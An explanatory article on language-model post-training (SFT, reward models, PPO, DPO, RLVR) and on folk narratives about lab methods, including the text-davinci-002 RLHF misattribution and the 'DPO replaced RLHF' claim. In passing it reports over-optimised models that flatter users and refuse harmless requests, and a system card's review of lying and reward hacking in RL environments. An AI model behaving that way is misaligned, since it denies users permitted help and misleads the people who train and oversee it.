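# How folk narratives about AI labs' post-training methods form and go wrong

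## What post-training is and how outsiders learn about it

Post-training is the training a developer gives a language model after pretraining to make it follow instructions, reason or behave in a chosen way. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text from web pages, books and code. The result, a base model, continues whatever text it receives. It has wide knowledge but answers a question only when an answer is the likely continuation. Post-training turns a base model into a chat assistant, a coding agent or a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

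The leading developers publish little about how they post-train their models, so outsiders also rely on tutorials, blogs and courses. Some of what these sources contain is folk narrative. A folk narrative is a widely repeated account of what labs do that is based more on inference, hearsay or simplification than on what the lab said about the model in question. "DPO replaced RLHF" is an example. A folk narrative can be right, but to judge whether it is, a reader needs to know what the methods are and what evidence outsiders have about their use.

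### The three stages of InstructGPT

The usual starting point is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe, the ordered list of post-training stages with their data. One prompt from OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), can illustrate the whole recipe. It asks the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation of a web page, where such a line could well appear in a list of exercises. InstructGPT's published answer begins "People went to the moon".

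In **supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, a contractor writes a good answer to the moon prompt, and OpenAI trains GPT-3 to reproduce it token by token. This is the same training task as in pretraining, applied to different text. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Some came from customers who had tried an earlier version of the models on OpenAI's test page, and the contractors wrote the rest. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test.

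**Reward model.** The fine-tuned model now writes several answers to the moon prompt, some of which may be too long or too technical for a child. A contractor ranks between four and nine of them from best to worst. Every pair in the ranking counts as a comparison, so nine answers yield 36. OpenAI then trains a second network, the reward model, on these comparisons. It starts from a fine-tuned model but outputs a single score for the whole answer instead of a next token. The rankings covered 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which limits how consistent a reward model trained on their rankings can be.

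**Reinforcement learning with PPO.** In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answers the moon prompt and the reward model scores the answer, with no person writing or ranking anything. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the language model so that answers that scored better than expected become more probable and those that scored worse become less probable. Another network, the value network, predicts the expected score. OpenAI ran this stage on 31,000 prompts, all from customers.

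The stages are less separate than the usual diagram suggests. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved model, and some of their own comparisons came from models already trained with PPO. They also found that PPO alone lowered the model's scores on several public language tests, so they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage. In their paper, "InstructGPT" refers to this mixed version by default, but their three-step summary of the method omits the mixing.

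The recipe became famous because of its results. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI said the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining did.

### Preferences and the objective in symbols

To turn rankings into scores, the second stage needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

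$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a score for the quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two explanations of the moon landing have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. If one explanation's reward is a point higher, the probability that the person prefers it is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%.

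Training the reward model means finding the function $r$ under which the contractors' actual choices are most probable. For each pair, training reduces $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w is the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by giving the contractors' own answers an average score of 0. The model also simplifies people by assuming that one scale of quality underlies everybody's choices, so it treats disagreement between contractors who want different things from an answer as noise.

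The third stage then has this objective, which in words is "maximize expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the starting model":

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $\pi$, the policy, is the language model in training. For a prompt $x$ it gives every possible answer a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$.
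- $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average: first over prompts from $D$, then over answers that the model itself writes.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the new model's answers.
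- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer sets. It fixes the price of moving away.

Suppose training has made one explanation of the moon landing ten times as probable as it was. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so the change is worthwhile only if that explanation receives at least 2.3$\beta$ more reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgment and is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, Lambert says that when the optimization goes too far, answers tend to grow long and flatter the user, and the model tends to refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a process on a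 Linux computer.

Nothing in the formula mentions PPO. It describes a goal, and PPO is one way of reaching it.

### Other methods

Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the objective above. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without using a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training.

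Rejection sampling is even simpler. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the best one and uses it for another round of SFT.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm like PPO, but it scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, so it does not need PPO's value network.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, which works for arithmetic or code. No program can check whether a six-year-old would follow an account of the moon landing, so such tasks still need some form of preference. RLVR is often mentioned together with GRPO, which is a training algorithm. RLVR describes only where the reward comes from, so a developer can also run PPO against a checking program, or GRPO against a reward model.

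Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher model. The simplest form is SFT on the teacher's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers, and training moves its token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Actual recipes combine these methods, so naming only one describes just part of how a model was trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that Lambert helped build: SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts.

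### Two senses of RLHF

In the narrow sense, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a reward model on human preferences and then optimizing the language model against it with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. People also use the term more broadly for any training on human preference data, including DPO.

Specialists use "RLHF" in both the narrow and the broad sense. Rafailov and colleagues keep mostly to the narrow one, calling their method "RL-free" and comparing it with "PPO-based RLHF". Lambert's book uses both. It introduces RLHF as the three-stage procedure with a reinforcement learning step, but it also describes rejection sampling as the most basic RLHF technique, although rejection sampling ends in ordinary fine-tuning. *The state of post-training in 2025*, published in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, separates the terms more clearly,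 with "preference finetuning" as the general term and RLHF as the special case from which it grew. Even the word "human" in the name now applies only loosely, since much of the feedback comes from AI models, as Lambert remarks in the lecture.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 with RLHF in the broad sense of training on human preferences, but not in the narrow sense of using a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO. The model card, the short description that accompanies a release, states that the tuned versions use SFT and "reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF)". The longer paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, and says Meta chose these over more complex reinforcement learning algorithms, which tend to be less stable and harder to scale. From Meta's own descriptions, someone who had read only the card could reasonably picture the InstructGPT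 diagram with PPO at the end, and someone who had read only the paper could report that Meta had given up RLHF.

The claim "DPO replaced RLHF" is ambiguous in the same way. If "RLHF" is meant in the narrow sense, the claim is about which algorithm labs use, and evidence could settle it. In the broad sense, DPO is a kind of RLHF, so the claim is confused.

### What outsiders have to go on

The best evidence available is usually a technical report, in which a developer describes how it built a model. The Llama 3 paper, for example, covers a model that people can download and use, names the methods, and gives a reason for choosing them. But the developer decides what goes into a report, and a later release under a similar name may have been trained differently.

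System cards are written to report a developer's safety tests, and they usually include a short passage on training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in that passage that OpenAI trains its reasoning models "to reason through reinforcement learning", but names neither an algorithm nor the source of the rewards. Other details are scattered through the card, such as that OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to harden it against malicious instructions. An outsider can conclude from this that reinforcement learning was a substantial part of the training, but not whether it involved human preferences, programs that check the model's output, or both.

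In Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from 2026, the section on training data and process has one sentence on post-training. It mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to align the model's behavior with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants the model to have. A later review of training data covers lying and reward hacking (collecting reward without doing the task as intended) in reinforcement learning environments, so post-training also includes reinforcement learning. A separate passage says crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection". This is good evidence that people still compare answers for Anthropic, but the passage is about Anthropic's models in general, not these two. It also doesn't specify whether the comparisons are used to train a reward model, used directly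 in a method like DPO, or used for some other purpose.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers now publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) discloses that the company generated synthetic training data with its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, among other models, and that experienced professionals created examples of real office work. The training passage of the system card contains neither fact. But the form has no field for methods. It also does not separate pretraining data from post-training data, so a reader cannot tell whether the synthetic data amounted to distillation in the sense above.

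Launch posts and staff remarks give less detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would fit almost any recent training recipe. A remark by a named employee can be more exact. According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice president of research, said that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs to train the model. The figure is specific and Clark is in a position to know it, but outsiders can't learn anything about post-training from it because his remark, as the article reports it, does not divide the total between stages. Such remarks also reach the public through a reporter's paraphrase or a clip from a longer talk, which can easily leave out the speaker's qualifications.

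Research papers are a more tempting source because they contain detail that cards and posts lack, but a paper describes the models in its experiments, which may differ from the ones customers use. This was true even of InstructGPT, the best-documented case. In a footnote to its own post on InstructGPT, OpenAI said that the versions customers were using were trained with the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later.

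Open code and data allow the strongest check. Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT*, the download page for one stage of Tülu 3, offers "fully open-source data, code, and recipes", so an outsider with enough computing power can repeat the training and compare the result. This covers only Ai2's work, since the model starts from a base model by Meta. A successful repetition shows that a method works, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic uses it.

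### Four grades of support

Because the sources differ so much, it helps to record where a claim about a model's training comes from. Four grades cover the cases.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Stated by the developer of this model | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists SFT, rejection sampling and DPO for Llama 3. |
| Stated by the developer of another model | Lambert describes post-training at closed labs as a large process with many stages, after citing reports on Llama 3.1 and on NVIDIA's Nemotron 4. |
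| Inferred by outsiders from evidence they give | Interconnects estimates that post-training Llama 3.1 cost more than $50 million, mainly from headcount and data costs. |
| Asserted without a source | Interconnects puts post-training at 40% or more of the total compute in models like OpenAI's o1. |

"Another model" includes an older model from the same company. A paper on InstructGPT is a developer's statement about InstructGPT, so a claim about GPT-6 Astra based on that paper belongs in the second grade.

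The grades describe how well each claim is supported, not whether it is true. The two figures from Interconnects come from the same post by the same well-informed author, and the one without a source may be more accurate. A developer's statement can be incomplete or flattering. Readers can use the grade to see how to check a claim and what would have to be true for it to hold.

A claim can also change grade as it gains detail. The claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF is of the first grade, because OpenAI said so in its ChatGPT announcement. Lambert quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI added that it was "using the same methods as InstructGPT, but with slight differences" in how it collected the data. Anyone who learned this from a tutorial in 2023 was right. But the familiar figures of 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts are for InstructGPT, and the differences in data collection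 are a reason not to apply them to ChatGPT.

According to Interconnects, Lambert's 2023 tutorial on post-training "felt like a review of the InstructGPT paper" and had no body of reproduced results behind it. Teaching materials also simplify details that are easy to check in the original paper. A table in Lambert's lecture lists about 100,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage. The slide omits the paper's actual figure of 31,000, which Lambert's book gives in brackets beside the same round number.

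## The belief that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF

In 2022 OpenAI offered a model called text-davinci-002 through its paid API. OpenAI had trained the model with a form of supervised fine-tuning, but many outside researchers believed it had used a reward model and PPO, as the InstructGPT paper describes. The name "InstructGPT" led to this early and well-documented mistake. One of the researchers who had repeated it also published the correction and explained how the mistake came about.

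### Near-certain answers

In November 2022 janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The term "mode collapse" comes from image generation, where it describes a network that keeps producing the same few kinds of picture. Janus used it for a language model with a drastic bias toward particular answers. Most of the evidence in the post concerns text-davinci-002.

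In one experiment, janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. The replies were nearly identical, stating that there is no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves. The model often gave a single next token a probability above 99%, while davinci, the original GPT-3, gave varied replies. Raising the temperature to 1.4, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. Janus also changed words partway through a reply and let the model continue. After one substantial change, the model still ended with exactly the same sentence.

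Another experiment had the models pick a random integer between 0 and 100. A fair choice would give each number a probability of about 1%. Davinci came fairly close, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Under other wordings, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. When the prompt described the number as a fair die roll, the model tended to pick the highest one. Its choices were relatively even, however, when the prompt imitated a Python session.

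Janus attributed this behavior to RLHF, which was a reasonable guess. A model trained only to predict text should spread probability across all the continuations that fit its data, while reinforcement learning pushes a model to concentrate on whatever scores best. The post also described two models that reinforcement learning really had narrowed. One was a summarizing model that OpenAI had optimized too far against its reward model, so that all its summaries followed the same odd template and contained spelling mistakes. The other came from an anecdote by Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that the company had accidentally over-optimized for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

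### What OpenAI had done

Janus then heard from "multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus took RLHF out of the post's title, put a correction at the top, and repeated it in a separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so that more people would see it. Janus left the body of the original unchanged and asked readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" wherever it referred to this model's training.

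The correction was still partly hearsay until OpenAI itself described the models in a "model index for researchers". According to the index, OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It had used the same method for text-davinci-001 and two smaller models. It trained its next model, text-davinci-003, using PPO against a reward model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, a review by one of the companies that supplied OpenAI's human feedback, gives the same account. It dates the release of text-davinci-003 to November 28 and calls it a "true" RLHF model. OpenAI has since removed the index, but a web archive has a copy.

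Under FeedME, a labeler might rate several explanations of the moon landing, and OpenAI would train the model to reproduce only those rated 7 out of 7. This resembles rejection sampling with a person in place of the reward model. Because people's judgments select the training data, FeedME arguably counts as RLHF in the broad sense. Some researchers argued that fine-tuning on highly rated samples is a kind of reinforcement learning, while others found that use of the term confusing. But janus's explanation depended on the narrow sense, in which a model is optimized for reward.

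### How the mistake arose

OpenAI's own announcement made the mistake easy. In January 2022 OpenAI wrote that "these InstructGPT models" were now the default on its API, and that its "core technique" for training InstructGPT models was RLHF. Together, the two statements implied that the API models had gone through PPO. The only qualification was the footnote about a "slightly different" method, and readers could not tell from it that this method did not use reinforcement learning. When janus wrote the correction, the footnote was still all janus could find on the subject.

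The belief arose when readers took a developer's statement about another model to be about the one they were using. Janus did not remember exactly how it became an assumption, but suggested in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that they might have mistaken "not being contradicted by people" who seemed to know for confirmation. For months janus had discussed the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. In the acknowledgements of *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus thanks people at Conjecture, Anthropic and OpenAI for useful discussions, so janus had reason to expect that someone would have corrected the mistake.

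Silence is weak evidence here. The people janus talked to may not have known how OpenAI trained the model, may have thought the difference too small to mention, or may have had to keep it confidential. Several of them may have relied on the same announcement. Janus wrote that the assumption was common on Twitter and in other posts, which would have made it look better supported than it was.

The model's behavior also strengthened the belief. Janus expected reinforcement learning to reduce the variety in a model's outputs, saw little variety, and became more confident that OpenAI had used it. This inference is sound only if other methods rarely have the same effect. Nobody had checked that, and text-davinci-002 turned out to have been trained with another method.

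The correction did not end the confusion. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper published almost a year later on an alternative to RLHF, expands FeedME as "feedback made easy" and imitates it by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on the preferred answers from 49,516 comparisons. Yet it credits the FeedME models to the InstructGPT paper, whose method uses PPO. In February 2025 people were still arguing over a forum post titled "OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF". One person replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied but had done little as an organization to clear the matter up. The footnote supports this milder view, since it made the announcement defensible but did little to inform people who read only the main text.

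### The comparison with text-davinci-003

The release of text-davinci-003 made a test possible by letting outsiders query a model that OpenAI had trained with PPO. In early 2023, other researchers at Conjecture compared the entropy of text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and their base model, code-davinci-002. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. The researchers used two of janus's random-number prompts and two of their own.

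The peak at 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. On janus's two prompts, the fine-tuned model collapsed and the RLHF model did not, the reverse of what the original title implied. The base model was not consistently the most varied across all four prompts. The researchers also repeated one of janus's fiction experiments, in which text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out early. The narrator also left in six of the old davinci's first ten completions, and three others fell into repetition. Janus had presented the early exit as peculiar to text-davinci-002, so this part of the original evidence is weaker than it looked.

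The researchers suggested that their result came from the KL penalty, which RLHF usually includes and ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. The penalty should limit how much variety the model loses, but they admitted that the mathematical limit might be too loose to matter in practice.

The researchers tested only four prompts, and the two new ones imitated a Python session and a command line. Janus had already reported that a Python prompt made text-davinci-002 behave fairly normally, so those two were unlikely to show a difference between the models. The API did not return probabilities for every token, which left the entropy figures uncertain. The researchers had also used davinci as the base model at first, and changed it after readers pointed out the error. They described themselves as "confident but not certain". After they had written the post, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed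 that post-training had made GPT-4's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy, and they added this as counterevidence.

A reader made the more basic objection that the entropy of single tokens can be high even when whole texts lack variety. The model in Christiano's anecdote could have had many possible words at every step and still have brought every story to a wedding. The same reader had found text-davinci-003 much narrower than text-davinci-002 at poetry, because it kept returning to cheerful rhymed verse even when told not to rhyme. The comparison therefore shows that janus's number result does not carry over to one RLHF model, but not that RLHF preserves variety in general.

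### Whether RLHF lay upstream

OpenAI used FeedME to train text-davinci-002 partly on samples from other models, and RLHF may have shaped those samples. When asked which models had written the samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7, Jan Leike, a co-author of OpenAI's announcement, said they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. His answer is quoted in the discussion under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

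If some of those models had gone through PPO, they could have acquired the narrow habits there, and supervised fine-tuning would then have copied the habits into text-davinci-002. In that case janus would have been wrong about how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 but partly right about where its behavior came from. But Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, and it could also have used FeedME or fine-tuning on human demonstrations alone.

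The Conjecture researchers thought text-davinci-003 counted against the explanation that text-davinci-002's answers were narrow because it was trained on samples from RLHF models. They reasoned that if RLHF models produce varied answers, training on their samples should not make another model's answers narrow. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002, so it cannot have produced those samples, and an earlier PPO model may have behaved differently. Outsiders cannot settle the point without the samples or a record of which models produced them.

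Janus's measurements of text-davinci-002 remain valid whichever explanation is right. They are evidence that a model can become extremely narrow without a final stage of reinforcement learning, but not of what PPO does.

### Later work on the loss of variety

More recent theory casts doubt on the idea that a KL penalty protects variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) contains an analysis of a population that disagrees about two answers. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the reward model captures this exactly. The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective then has these odds:

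$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model gives both answers equal probability and 60% of people prefer the first, the odds of preference are 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises 1.5 to the tenth power, and the trained model gives the first answer about 98% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, a majority of 51% gives the same result. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for $\beta$. The penalty still applies at these settings, but it is too weak to stop the model from almost always giving the majority's answer. DPO has the same optimum, so the problem is not specific to PPO.

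The formula does not explain a preference for 97. Raters presumably have no favorite random number, and if $p$ is exactly one half, the odds do not change. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes a mechanism that could apply even then. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning can settle on one of several equally good answers, because each time an answer is rewarded, it becomes more likely to be sampled and rewarded again. The paper also reports a loss of diversity during supervised fine-tuning, so it too gives no reason to blame reinforcement learning alone.

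The closest thing to a controlled test used Olmo 3, an open family of models from Ai2 with published checkpoints for every post-training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. They generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Two of the model lineages, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity.

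| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Earlier papers attributed the loss of diversity to DPO in storytelling, the reward stage in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that where the loss occurs depends on the training data. Think learned from the outputs of only two teacher models and lost most of its diversity at once. Instruct's data came from more sources, and it lost more at the DPO stage. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT stage starts from the Think model, which had already lost diversity. Some of the loss is desirable, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers.

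Their results also support the objection to measuring single tokens, because a model can use many different words to tell much the same story. On a creative writing task, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on another.

None of this settles what caused the behavior of text-davinci-002. The reinforcement learning stage in Think and Instruct used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so the study did not test PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences. One of Think's two teachers, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so some of the narrowness that appears at the SFT stage may have come from that teacher.

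## How the claim that DPO replaced RLHF arose

People had mistakenly credited reinforcement learning for text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without it. About a year later, a claim in the opposite direction spread, that developers no longer needed reinforcement learning because DPO had replaced RLHF. This claim grew out of a correct mathematical result from May 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can pursue the RLHF objective without training a separate reward model or running PPO. By January 2024, a headline writer was asking whether this was the end of RLHF.

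### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective that PPO maximizes in the last stage of InstructGPT's recipe, which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. PPO approaches the solution by trial and error, whereas Rafailov and colleagues write it down exactly for any reward function $r$.

The KL divergence is itself an average over the model's answers, so both parts of the objective fit inside one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximum into a minimum:

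$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

This suggests a candidate for the best policy. Take the reference model and multiply each answer's probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so that answers with a high reward gain the most. The results no longer add up to 1, so divide them by their total, $Z(x)$:

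$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

For each prompt, the quantity to minimize equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

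Other researchers had known this formula for years, but it is of little direct use. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute for a language model. The new idea was to use the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels. If $h^*(y)$ stands for the logarithm in the first term, the log-ratio of answer $y$, what remains is

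$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h^*(y_1) - h^*(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and to look for the parameters $\theta$ that make people's actual choices most probable. This gives the DPO loss for winners $y_w$ and losers $y_l$, where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio for $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

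DPO's loss is the loss that trained the reward model in InstructGPT's second stage, with log-ratios of probabilities in place of the reward model's scores. This explains the DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

Suppose a contractor preferred a simple explanation of the moon landing to a technical one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the paper's default. After some training, the simple explanation has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model. The technical one has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives implied rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The model gives the contractor's choice a probability of $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios were zero, so the probability was 50% and the loss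 was 0.69.

The size of the next update depends on how badly the model still orders the pair. In the example, the update's weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. A pair in the wrong order has a weight above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

Because the loss depends only on the margin, log-ratios of −1 and −6 would also give a loss of 0.47. The simple explanation would then have fallen to 37% of its original probability, and the model would be giving other answers that nobody had compared. In *Lecture 6* of the course on RLHF, Lambert shows the margin widening in a real training run while the preferred answers can still lose probability.

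DPO and PPO thus aim at the same solution, but the derivation doesn't show how close each comes to it with a limited set of comparisons.

### What the 2023 paper tested

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In one, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier provided both the preferences and the true score. Over 22 training runs with several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at any given distance from the reference model. It even did better than a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly.

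In the summarization task, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was used on Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones and chose DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. When human volunteers compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

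The evidence on dialogue was weaker because the researchers had no good PPO model for comparison. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's public set of 170,000 conversations. They tried a PPO model from a well-known source but could not get it to do better than the base model, so they used a "rough proxy" for PPO, which was to generate 128 answers and pick the best with a reward model. DPO did about as well or better, with far less computation per answer.

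From this they concluded that DPO was "at least as effective as existing methods" on such tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They left larger models to future work and said that how DPO generalizes needed more study. The practical benefit they claimed was a lower barrier to training models on preferences. This claim is about who can do such training, and it would hold even if the largest developers never changed their methods.

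### How the claim spread

For several months, few people used DPO successfully. According to Lambert, researchers first had to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. *Zephyr* (2023), published in October, described the small open chat model that, in Lambert's account, started DPO's wide adoption. Ai2 followed in November with Tülu 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters. The Tülu 2 paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), removed one doubt about DPO by reporting that training was stable at that size, which is more than ten times the size of GPT-J.

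ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL*, an explanatory article for a machine learning conference, covers the paper's main findings on DPO at length. With DPO, the largest Tülu 2 scored 95.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, against 89.4 for a version of GPT-3.5. DPO also made the answers longer and lowered the score on a multilingual test. These results show that DPO works on a large model, but they cannot show that PPO would have done worse, because they only compare Tülu 2 with and without DPO, or with other companies' models.

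By then researchers were arguing about it on Twitter. On November 21 Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, wrote that DPO was "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data", because it does not explore new answers. In early December Lambert, who had worked on Tülu 2 and had reason to promote DPO, reviewed the dispute in the Interconnects post *Do we need RL for RLHF?* and found most of the evidence "not conclusive". He credited the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and a search for good settings, and wrote that it seemed "up to chance" that the breakthrough models used DPO.

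Two results in favor of reinforcement learning received the same treatment there. The developers of Starling, another small chat model, had found no significant gain from DPO, but their starting model had already had a different kind of preference training. NVIDIA had found a slight advantage for PPO, but had run DPO at a learning rate of 0.000009, while the more successful DPO projects used rates like 0.0000005.

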